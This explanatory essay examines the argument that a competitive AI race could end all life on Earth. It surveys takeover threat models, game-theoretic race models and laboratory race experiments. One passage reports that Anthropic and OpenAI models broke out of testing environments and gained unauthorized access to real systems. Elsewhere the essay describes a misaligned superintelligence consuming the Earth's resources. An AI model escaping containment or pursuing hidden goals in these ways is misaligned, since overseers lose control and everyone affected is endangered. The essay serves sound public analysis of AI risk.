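# The Argument That an Uncontrolled AI Race Could End All Life on Earth

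## The argument in five steps

Some researchers argue that companies and states competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster that kills every living thing on Earth. Most warnings about advanced AI stop at human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher and co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in a TIME magazine article on 29 March 2023. He wrote that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human and "all biological life on Earth" to die soon afterwards.

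Yudkowsky's main reason was that there would be no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. He called getting it right on the first critical try "an extraordinary ask" in any science. He also thought that AI developers fell short of the standards that apply to an ordinary road bridge, and that the power of AI systems was growing far faster than anyone's ability to direct them. These are reasons to expect people to lose control of such a system and perhaps die as a result. They don't show that grasses, beetles or bacteria would die too, which would need a separate argument.

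### The basic terms

An AI *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. *Training* sets these weights, which start out random. The computer gives the model an example, checks the output against the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that answer more likely. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says that after billions of repetitions, the model reliably gives intelligent outputs. Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion weights and tell what behaviour they encode. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats this as a glaring drawback of the method.

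*Compute* is the hardware and computing operations that developers use to train and run models and to test ideas. An *AI agent* is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, such as by writing and running its own programs. *Superintelligence* means AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and a *misaligned* system pursues other goals. Saying that an AI has goals implies nothing about whether it has feelings. Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win only in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, give this example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

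### The premises and what they support

An *AI race* is competition in which each developer or state gains by reaching more capable AI before its rivals. The case that such a race could end all life has five premises:

1. Competition leads developers to accept dangers that they would refuse if they had no rivals.
2. Companies and states are racing now, although they could choose otherwise.
3. AI that improves AI may compress years of progress into months.
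4. Systems that arrive so fast may escape human control.
5. An AI out of human control would destroy the living world.

The conclusion depends much more on premises 4 and 5 than on the rest. If a single company developed AI slowly and without a rival, but still ended up with a superintelligence it could not correct, everything would still die if premise 5 were true. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly this view. Their thesis covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", with or without a competitor.

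Premises 1 to 3 add an account of why somebody would build the dangerous system soon, why the builders would carry on after seeing the danger, and why they would have little time to repair mistakes. Someone who rejects premise 3 has reason to hope for more time, but no assurance that control will last. The words "although they could choose otherwise" in premise 2 don't affect the prediction, but they matter to the warning drawn from it, which would be of little use to people who could not act on it.

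For the last two premises the arithmetic is simple:

*chance that all life dies through loss of control = chance of loss of control × chance that all life dies, given loss of control*

The same formula applies to human extinction, with "all humans die" in place of "all life dies". Since the death of all life includes the death of all humans, human extinction is at least as likely as the death of all life. Evidence that microbes would survive a rogue AI therefore lowers the estimate for the death of all life but does not change the estimate for human extinction.

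Even if the argument fails at its last step, it can still support a grave conclusion. If hardy organisms survive the disaster, humans could still go extinct. If some people survive too, the disaster would be very large, and humans might never regain control of their future.

Even if premise 4 is false and people keep full control of their machines, a race could end badly, because people can use AI to kill. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that he considered human misuse the greater risk "in the next year or two", according to Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026). Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction and covers malicious use in a separate section of its chapter on risks.

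How likely the premises must be also depends on how strongly someone states the conclusion. To show that a race *could* end all life, each premise needs some real chance of being true. Yudkowsky in 2023 *expected* the outcome, so the premises he relies on must be likely to all hold together. If five independent premises each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. It would be unfair to use this illustrative figure against Yudkowsky, because his conclusion does not require all five.

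### Two meanings of "uncontrolled"

An uncontrolled *race* is one in which no law, treaty or enforceable agreement obliges the competitors to slow down as the danger grows. An uncontrolled *AI* is a system that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace, which researchers call loss of control.

Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, had pledged in its safety charter to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models. In 2026 it removed the pledge, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. Such a pledge is not a "binding" limit on a race, because the company can withdraw it on its own once keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

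Loss of control also has a strict meaning. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and its chief rival, OpenAI, each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), both companies then paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. People could still intervene, so these containment failures fell short of loss of control.

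An uncontrolled race and an uncontrolled AI can each occur without the other. Governments might impose strict limits on compute and still get an AI that nobody can correct, if the dangerous advance came from better algorithms. An unlimited race might produce systems that obey their owners perfectly, though everyone else would then have to worry about what the owners did with them. The five-step argument treats the uncontrolled race as the cause of the uncontrolled AI. A critic can accept that no binding limits exist and still deny that the race will lead to an AI nobody can control.

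### From Turing to September 2026

The worry about losing control of machines is nearly as old as the computer. The timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the British mathematician Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave a reason this could happen quickly. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argues that a machine far better than humans at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, so it could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

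Good drew a hopeful conclusion from this. He believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make. He added a condition that people who quote him often leave out. The machine had to be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Good's 1965 argument therefore already contained premise 3 and the doubt behind premise 4. His famous passage has nothing about rival developers or other species.

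By 2023 the heads of some AI companies were voicing the concern too. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not. So short a statement could attract so many signatures partly because it commits nobody to a mechanism, a date or a probability. The signatures are good evidence that informed people took the risk seriously, but they don't show which of the five premises those people accepted.

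Yudkowsky and Soares, who had both signed, published their book in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and the present understanding of AI, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They reason that developers grow models through training without understanding the result, and that training rewards outward behaviour but leaves inner drives to chance. Evolution did something similar when it gave humans a taste for sugar, and humans went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. They argue that a superintelligence with equally unforeseen goals would take the resources that people live on, much as people clear the forests of orangutans without any ill will toward them. They are sure that it would win a conflict with humans.

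The thesis sentence is only about people, but the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares describe is broader. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that the AI most likely "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". In the book's fictional scenario, the AI covers the planet with power plants and solar panels. Few forests would survive that, so they come close to the claim in TIME without making it their thesis. They also say they are not completely certain, and compare their title to shouting "You'll die!" to a friend who is lifting a vial of poison.

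Kraus, who found the book's case vivid but unproven, argued that it turns on three open questions:

- *How hard is alignment?* This bears on premise 4. Evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes, and AI developers can do all of that.
- *Would a misaligned AI succeed in overthrowing humanity?* An AI may slip out of control and still lack the means to kill everyone, a gap that premise 5 passes over.
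- *What will happen before the first superhuman system exists?* Visible harm could alarm governments into action, which would weaken premise 2, and developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, and methods that worked on the weak system may fail on the strong one. Kraus replied that they give no clear reason to expect such a sharp break between the two. The disagreement is over whether AI abilities will increase suddenly or gradually, which neither side has settled. Kraus's objections weaken the book's claim that extinction will happen far more than the claim that it could, and he thought that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

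The argument reached its largest audience a year later, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. In his firsthand account, which matches premises 1 and 2, researchers see the hazards but continue because they believe that a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

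Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Yudkowsky, an outsider, had written "There is no plan" three and a half years earlier. Hubinger's statement is stronger evidence because he is responsible for this work and his employer had little to gain from the admission.

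Sceptics doubt that last point. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and frightening warnings can make a product look powerful. In an interview for ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the extinction arguments as "sci-fi" that helps the companies recruit. The suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive issues the warning, but it fits Coxon poorly because he left the industry.

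Coxon and Hubinger were talking only about people, and Coxon conceded that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" even for human extinction. Russell came closest to the claim about all life. He told AFP that a future AI, though no current one, might act in ways beyond human understanding, such as removing oxygen from the atmosphere, but he did not describe how. He said that chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out, and that people are in the same position with a superintelligence. The comparison is a fair reason not to dismiss premise 5 merely because nobody can spell out the method. It is not a reason to think that an AI would want the oxygen gone, or that organisms that live without oxygen would die too.

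## Why competition can make developers accept more risk

Safety work takes time. A developer without rivals loses only that time, but one in an AI race may also lose the whole prize to a less careful rival. Premise 1 depends on this difference. Researchers have studied it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and more recently with experiments.

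A game-theoretic model can show how much danger players with given aims and knowledge will accept, but not whether any real company or government has those aims. In the models in this section, the severity of a disaster also depends only on the players' losses. A company destroyed in a disaster loses the same amount whether or not other life survives, so the results apply equally to human extinction and to the loss of all life.

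### A leader with a rival close behind

The model that later work builds on came from the University of Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities matter:

- *Skill* is how good a team is at building AI.
- *Safety level*, written s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). If the team wins, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
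- *Enmity*, written e, is how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. At an enmity of 1, it would as soon see a disaster as see the rival succeed.

The team with the highest score finishes first. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, so each unit of safety it adds slows it by one unit.

Suppose that two teams know each other's skills and the leader is ahead by some gap. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − gap. Overtaking would then be worth about s − gap to the rival, since that is its chance of a safe win. Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds times the value the rival puts on that success. The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

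s − gap ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ gap / e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that keeps the rival from trying. This level, s, is the gap divided by the enmity, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, the level rises to 0.4 and the chance falls to 60 percent. Two teams with equal skill take no precautions. When one team has a lead, it would also have won if both had taken every precaution, so it accepts the extra danger only to avoid losing to a rival that takes fewer precautions.

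The 80 percent figure depends on the scale Armstrong and his co-authors use to measure skill and safety. Nobody knows how to place a real company on that scale, so the figure isn't a forecast. Only the direction of the effects carries over to real companies: a close race and hostility between rivals both lower the safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the skills that teams might have. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

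| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the risk here, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete.

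More surprisingly, Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that teams would be safer not knowing how they compare with their rivals. A leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team without this information chooses one level of precaution for the average case. The researchers recommended building trust between rivals to reduce enmity, and merging projects to reduce the number of teams.

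### A disaster that hits everyone

In that model, the teams weigh the disaster against the prize. But Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that the size of the disaster may not affect the timing of a race at all. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can. Only one deployment happens, and nobody can reverse it. The deployment is safe with probability π. Otherwise, each player suffers a loss of D, including the one that did not deploy.

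Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of building it, and S the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The two positions are then worth:

- *Deploying first:* (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- *Coming second:* SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as going first is worth more than coming second. The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is a trigger value:

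V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If the cost is 1, the chance of safety is 50% and the winner takes everything (S = 0), the trigger is a value of 2. With D at 10, a player breaks even only at a value of 12, because the prize must make up for the expected disaster. Between 2 and 12, both players rush to deploy something they expect to leave them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the break-even value rises to 102 but the trigger stays at 2, so a worse disaster widens the region.

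Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the threat of retaliation counts only against striking, and the more destructive a war would be, the stronger a country's reason for starting it must be. In Tan's race, holding back does not protect a developer from a rival's mistake.

Each player has more incentive to hurry if it thinks it is more careful than its rival, because deploying first then also seems to reduce the danger by keeping the sloppier rival from doing so. Tan calls this added incentive a "saviour premium". It equals D times the difference between the two players' chances of safety, so a worse potential disaster makes the player hurry more. Anthropic argued similarly when it dropped its pledge to halt, saying that less cautious rivals would dominate.

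Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is *private liability*, a penalty that only the player who deploys an unsafe system pays, so it does not cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 10 raises the trigger from 2 to 12. A penalty of 20, twice D, raises it to 22, the value at which deployment stops being a loss for the two players together. The deploying player would still expect to lose at 22, but goes ahead because coming second would be just as bad. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Tan would make developers hand over the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

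*Prize-sharing* raises S, the loser's share, for instance through a treaty that redistributes the profits from AGI. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 5/11, or about 45.5 percent, also raises the trigger to 22, and an equal split removes any reason to hurry. Small shares have little effect, since giving the loser a quarter only raises the trigger from 2 to 4.

Both remedies would be hard to put into practice. Tan concedes that no company or state could post a bond of twice the cost of global ruin, so a real bond would narrow the suicide region without closing it. Prize-sharing requires someone who can make the winner share, but Tan assumes that the winner dominates everyone else militarily and economically, and such a winner could keep the whole prize.

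Tan's argument also casts doubt on the common hope that a limited AI disaster would make people more cautious. Such a "warning shot" would raise everyone's estimate of D, but the trigger does not depend on D. It would help only if it led governments to impose liability or sharing.

The weak point is that Tan's players compare going first only with coming second, on the assumption that somebody is about to deploy. If neither deploys, neither suffers the loss, and a player who could count on the other's restraint would have good reason to prefer that. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default, but this is a claim about rivals' behaviour that the algebra does not prove.

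### Rivals that can watch each other and adjust

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replaced the single irreversible decision with a continual choice of speed. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each can see how far the other has got. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

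A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's capability grows, where α is larger than β. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In this model, a firm that paces moves at speed g along the threshold.

When the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ and the firms discount future profits at rate r, the comparison for two tied firms at the threshold takes only a few lines. For each unit of current profit:

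- Pacing together is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)), because profits grow more slowly but nothing threatens them.
- Racing together is worth 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)), because profits grow at full speed but may end at any time.

Pacing is worth at least as much when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), meaning the hazard avoided is at least as large as the profit growth given up. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.04 a year, the cutoff for λ is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2 percent a year.

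Wanting a joint slowdown is not the same as getting one, so there is a higher cutoff too. Against a rival that races no matter what, a leader that slows down gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10, this comes to 5 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh's three regions then look like this:

- *Hazard below 2 percent a year:* the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps tied firms pacing forever. (In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own plan.)
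- *Between 2 and 5 percent:* racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- *Above 5 percent:* pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing no longer is, because a leader would gain by slowing down even alone.

A steady 2 percent a year adds up to an 18 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Firms that care only about profit would accept a somewhat smaller risk than that even if they understood and trusted each other. If racing together raised profits by 40 percent a year instead of 4, the cutoff would be 20 percent a year. Nobody has measured α and β for AI companies, and their profits could grow very fast, so their cutoff could be much higher than the 2 percent in the example. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't care whether anyone dies, and firms that did would start pacing at a lower hazard.

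Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.9, the 2 percent cutoff falls to 0.4 percent, since pacing then slows growth only a little. But if capability is already above the threshold, the firms would have to pause until safety catches up, and they would face the hazard while they wait. With a discount rate of 6 percent and a hazard of 3 percent, the formulas imply that tied firms would pause for up to about five years. If the wait were longer, they would race, even though they would have paced had capability not started above the threshold.

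These results assume that firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that develop models internally and reveal them only at deployment, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and have a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. Pacing fails at any lag below the lower cutoff, can survive any lag above the upper one, and holds between the two only if the lag is short enough. In the example (with the same 6 percent discount rate), the longest tolerable lag is about nine years at a hazard of 3 percent but only ten months at 2.1 percent. Hidden progress is therefore most harmful to pacing where the case for pacing is already weak. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator inside each company to report on models before their release.

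This differs from the finding that teams are safer in ignorance because each team in Armstrong's model chooses only once, so it can use news about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use that news to check that the other side is keeping to a slow pace, and to punish it if it is not. Tan expects both effects. Reliable monitoring would calm the race while AGI is far off, but could set off a sprint at the end, when the side that is behind sees that its rival is about to win.

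### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

Tan's answer is no, and Fudenberg and Koh's is yes. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Tan makes the disaster more severe, while Fudenberg and Koh make it more likely. A more likely disaster also raises the trigger somewhat in Tan's model, because it makes the prize less certain. In the example, the trigger rises from 2 to 4 if the chance of safety falls from one half to one quarter.

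The rest of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what restraint can achieve. If there is one irreversible deployment and a rival is about to make it, holding back changes who wins but does not prevent the disaster. If firms set their speed continuously and can see what the others are doing, restraint by one can lead to restraint by both, which reduces the danger. This mutual restraint is more valuable when the danger is greater.

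AI development so far looks more like the second situation. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, release one model after another, earn money from each and can change their pace between releases. Coming second has still brought rewards. Tan's assumptions would fit better near the end of a race in which one final step gave the winner lasting dominance. Whether such a step exists depends largely on premise 3, but a company that believes it exists may already act as Tan predicts, even if the company is wrong.

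Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it rises. Real developers can't measure either, and Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence suggests that they may not even know what the threshold consists of. Two firms that both want to stay below it could disagree about whether they have crossed it, and the more optimistic one would keep going.

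### Would states agree to stop?

Much of the public case for racing treats the rivalry between countries as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this case, which it sums up as the argument that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

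*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, works out when this description is correct. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half.

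If the rival stays on the baseline path, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country has a one in four chance of winning, then accelerating alone gains 0.25 × 80 = 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate first, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once its rival has accelerated, a country bears c whatever it does and may as well compete. Tan's cancellation applies here too, but it depends on what the rival has done, so the countries can avoid it if both start with restraint.

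Games with two stable outcomes like this are called *coordination games*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly described the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argued that if the assumptions that make a race look attractive are true, the race is also extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

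Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to maintain if it brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI seems far away. If the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint becomes harder as AGI's expected arrival gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish a country that cheats. Even if both countries want to hold back, each needs a way to verify that the other is doing so.

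*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026), a paper led from KU Leuven in Belgium, calculates how bad a catastrophe must be to deter states from racing. In its model, two states each choose between pausing, which is treated as perfectly safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs C. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, but here C can exceed 1, as one would expect for human extinction.

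For two states with equal capability, their formulas give the following minimum values of C:

| Assumptions | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

"Uncertainty" here means uncertainty about the technology, which makes the winner harder to predict. In the top row, the states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above 8.9, each state pauses regardless of what the other does. In the wide range between, the outcome depends on trust. Most people would surely put extinction above 1.6, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma, but trust becomes unnecessary only at a much higher figure.

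If one state is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale, under the assumptions of the top row, it prefers to pause once C exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the other state tries to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If the leader pauses alone, the state that is willing to take the risk could therefore win the race.

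Roussel and colleagues drew the rough 15 percent figure from expert surveys, and they treat each country as one rational actor with no elections or lobbies. In practice, it also matters how large leaders *believe* C to be. The researchers say this perceived cost is rising, but their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, which are indirect signs of what a head of government would give up. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to look harder at their claim that the perceived cost is rising.

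### Races in the laboratory

All these models assume players who calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played the part of a company competing with one other. In every round both chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points:

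| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had got furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them. Winners, but not losers, then risked losing everything. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it less often.

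These rules reward taking some risk even in the most dangerous group. If a rival plays Safe for nine rounds, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who instead plays Unsafe in one round has a 10 percent risk of losing everything but otherwise wins outright, and earns about 99 points on average.

The two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk, which a separate task measured, did not predict their choices. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the tables agree on this direction.)

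In one of the researchers' analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were ahead also tended to be more careful than those who were behind. This effect of position, which gave the paper its title, was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the main analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered beforehand, both effects narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals, and weaker support to the idea that fear of falling behind drives it.

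In August 2026 a team that included both researchers repeated the game with language models, AI systems that produce text, as the players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found no common tendency among the models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models from Google. Most of the models also played in a narrow range of ways, although OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano varied more. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven typical patterns of play, people showed all eleven and Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

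Such choices may reflect little understanding of the race. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the game only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed with the wording. When the options were labelled P and Q instead of "Safe" and "Unsafe", swapping the two letters changed how the model responded to different cover stories, although the game was the same.

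In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues found that having more competitors did not consistently increase Unsafe play. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as people seemed to. Its Unsafe rate was 33 percent in last place and 20 percent in the lead. But when the instructions described the company's head as fond of risk, the model took more risks in the lead than when it was behind.

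Neither experiment reproduces the situation of a frontier developer. The players were strangers who met online for a short time. They could not negotiate, sign a treaty or inspect each other's work, and they had no regulator. A real company can be sued, and it has investors who may push it to go faster and employees who can resign in protest, as Coxon did. The most important difference is that a player who chooses Unsafe endangers only themselves. If a reckless winner is ruined, the loser still keeps their points. The results therefore don't show whether people would hold back, or rush ahead as Tan predicts, if one company's mistake could kill everyone.

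## Whether AI companies and governments are racing, and whether they could slow down

Premise 2 claims that companies and governments are racing now but could choose otherwise. Their actions in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence for this than any laboratory game, and lend some support to both halves of the claim. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its main safety promise, citing its rivals' behaviour. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed parts of their work without being legally required to.

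### Signs of a race between companies

Anthropic's pledge to halt dated from its 2023 safety policy. Under the February version, Anthropic delays development only if it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026), a Chinese account of Coxon's resignation. A company that thought it was second could continue under this rule however dangerous its model looked. If every frontier developer adopted the rule, only the leader would ever have to slow down, and in a close race each company might think another was ahead.

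The new version has some merit. As the Oxford model implies, a developer with a comfortable lead can most easily take precautions. A conditional promise may also be better than an absolute one that the company would break under pressure, though the absolute promise lasted less than three years.

Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This belief underlies Tan's saviour premium. Coxon could have misread other people's beliefs, but Anthropic's own reason for dropping the pledge is consistent with his account.

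Commercial competition also makes it harder to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard as they prepared their share sales, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The report adds that some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed. A company losing ground to its main rival has an obvious reason to avoid further delays.

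On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, published a much sharper one that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the February change, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Such a broad group is unusual, but some signatories may have had reasons that had little to do with safety, and the signatures add no new facts about what Anthropic did.

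On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, although talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but outsiders cannot tell from them who is right. The researchers also said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which could happen even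 if OpenAI's account is accurate.

### What the United States and China are racing for

American officials describe AI as a contest with China that the United States must win. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance considered whether the country could pause if it had to, and worried that China might continue and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. Industry leaders often talk the same way. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for binding audits but also presented AI as a strategic weapon of states.

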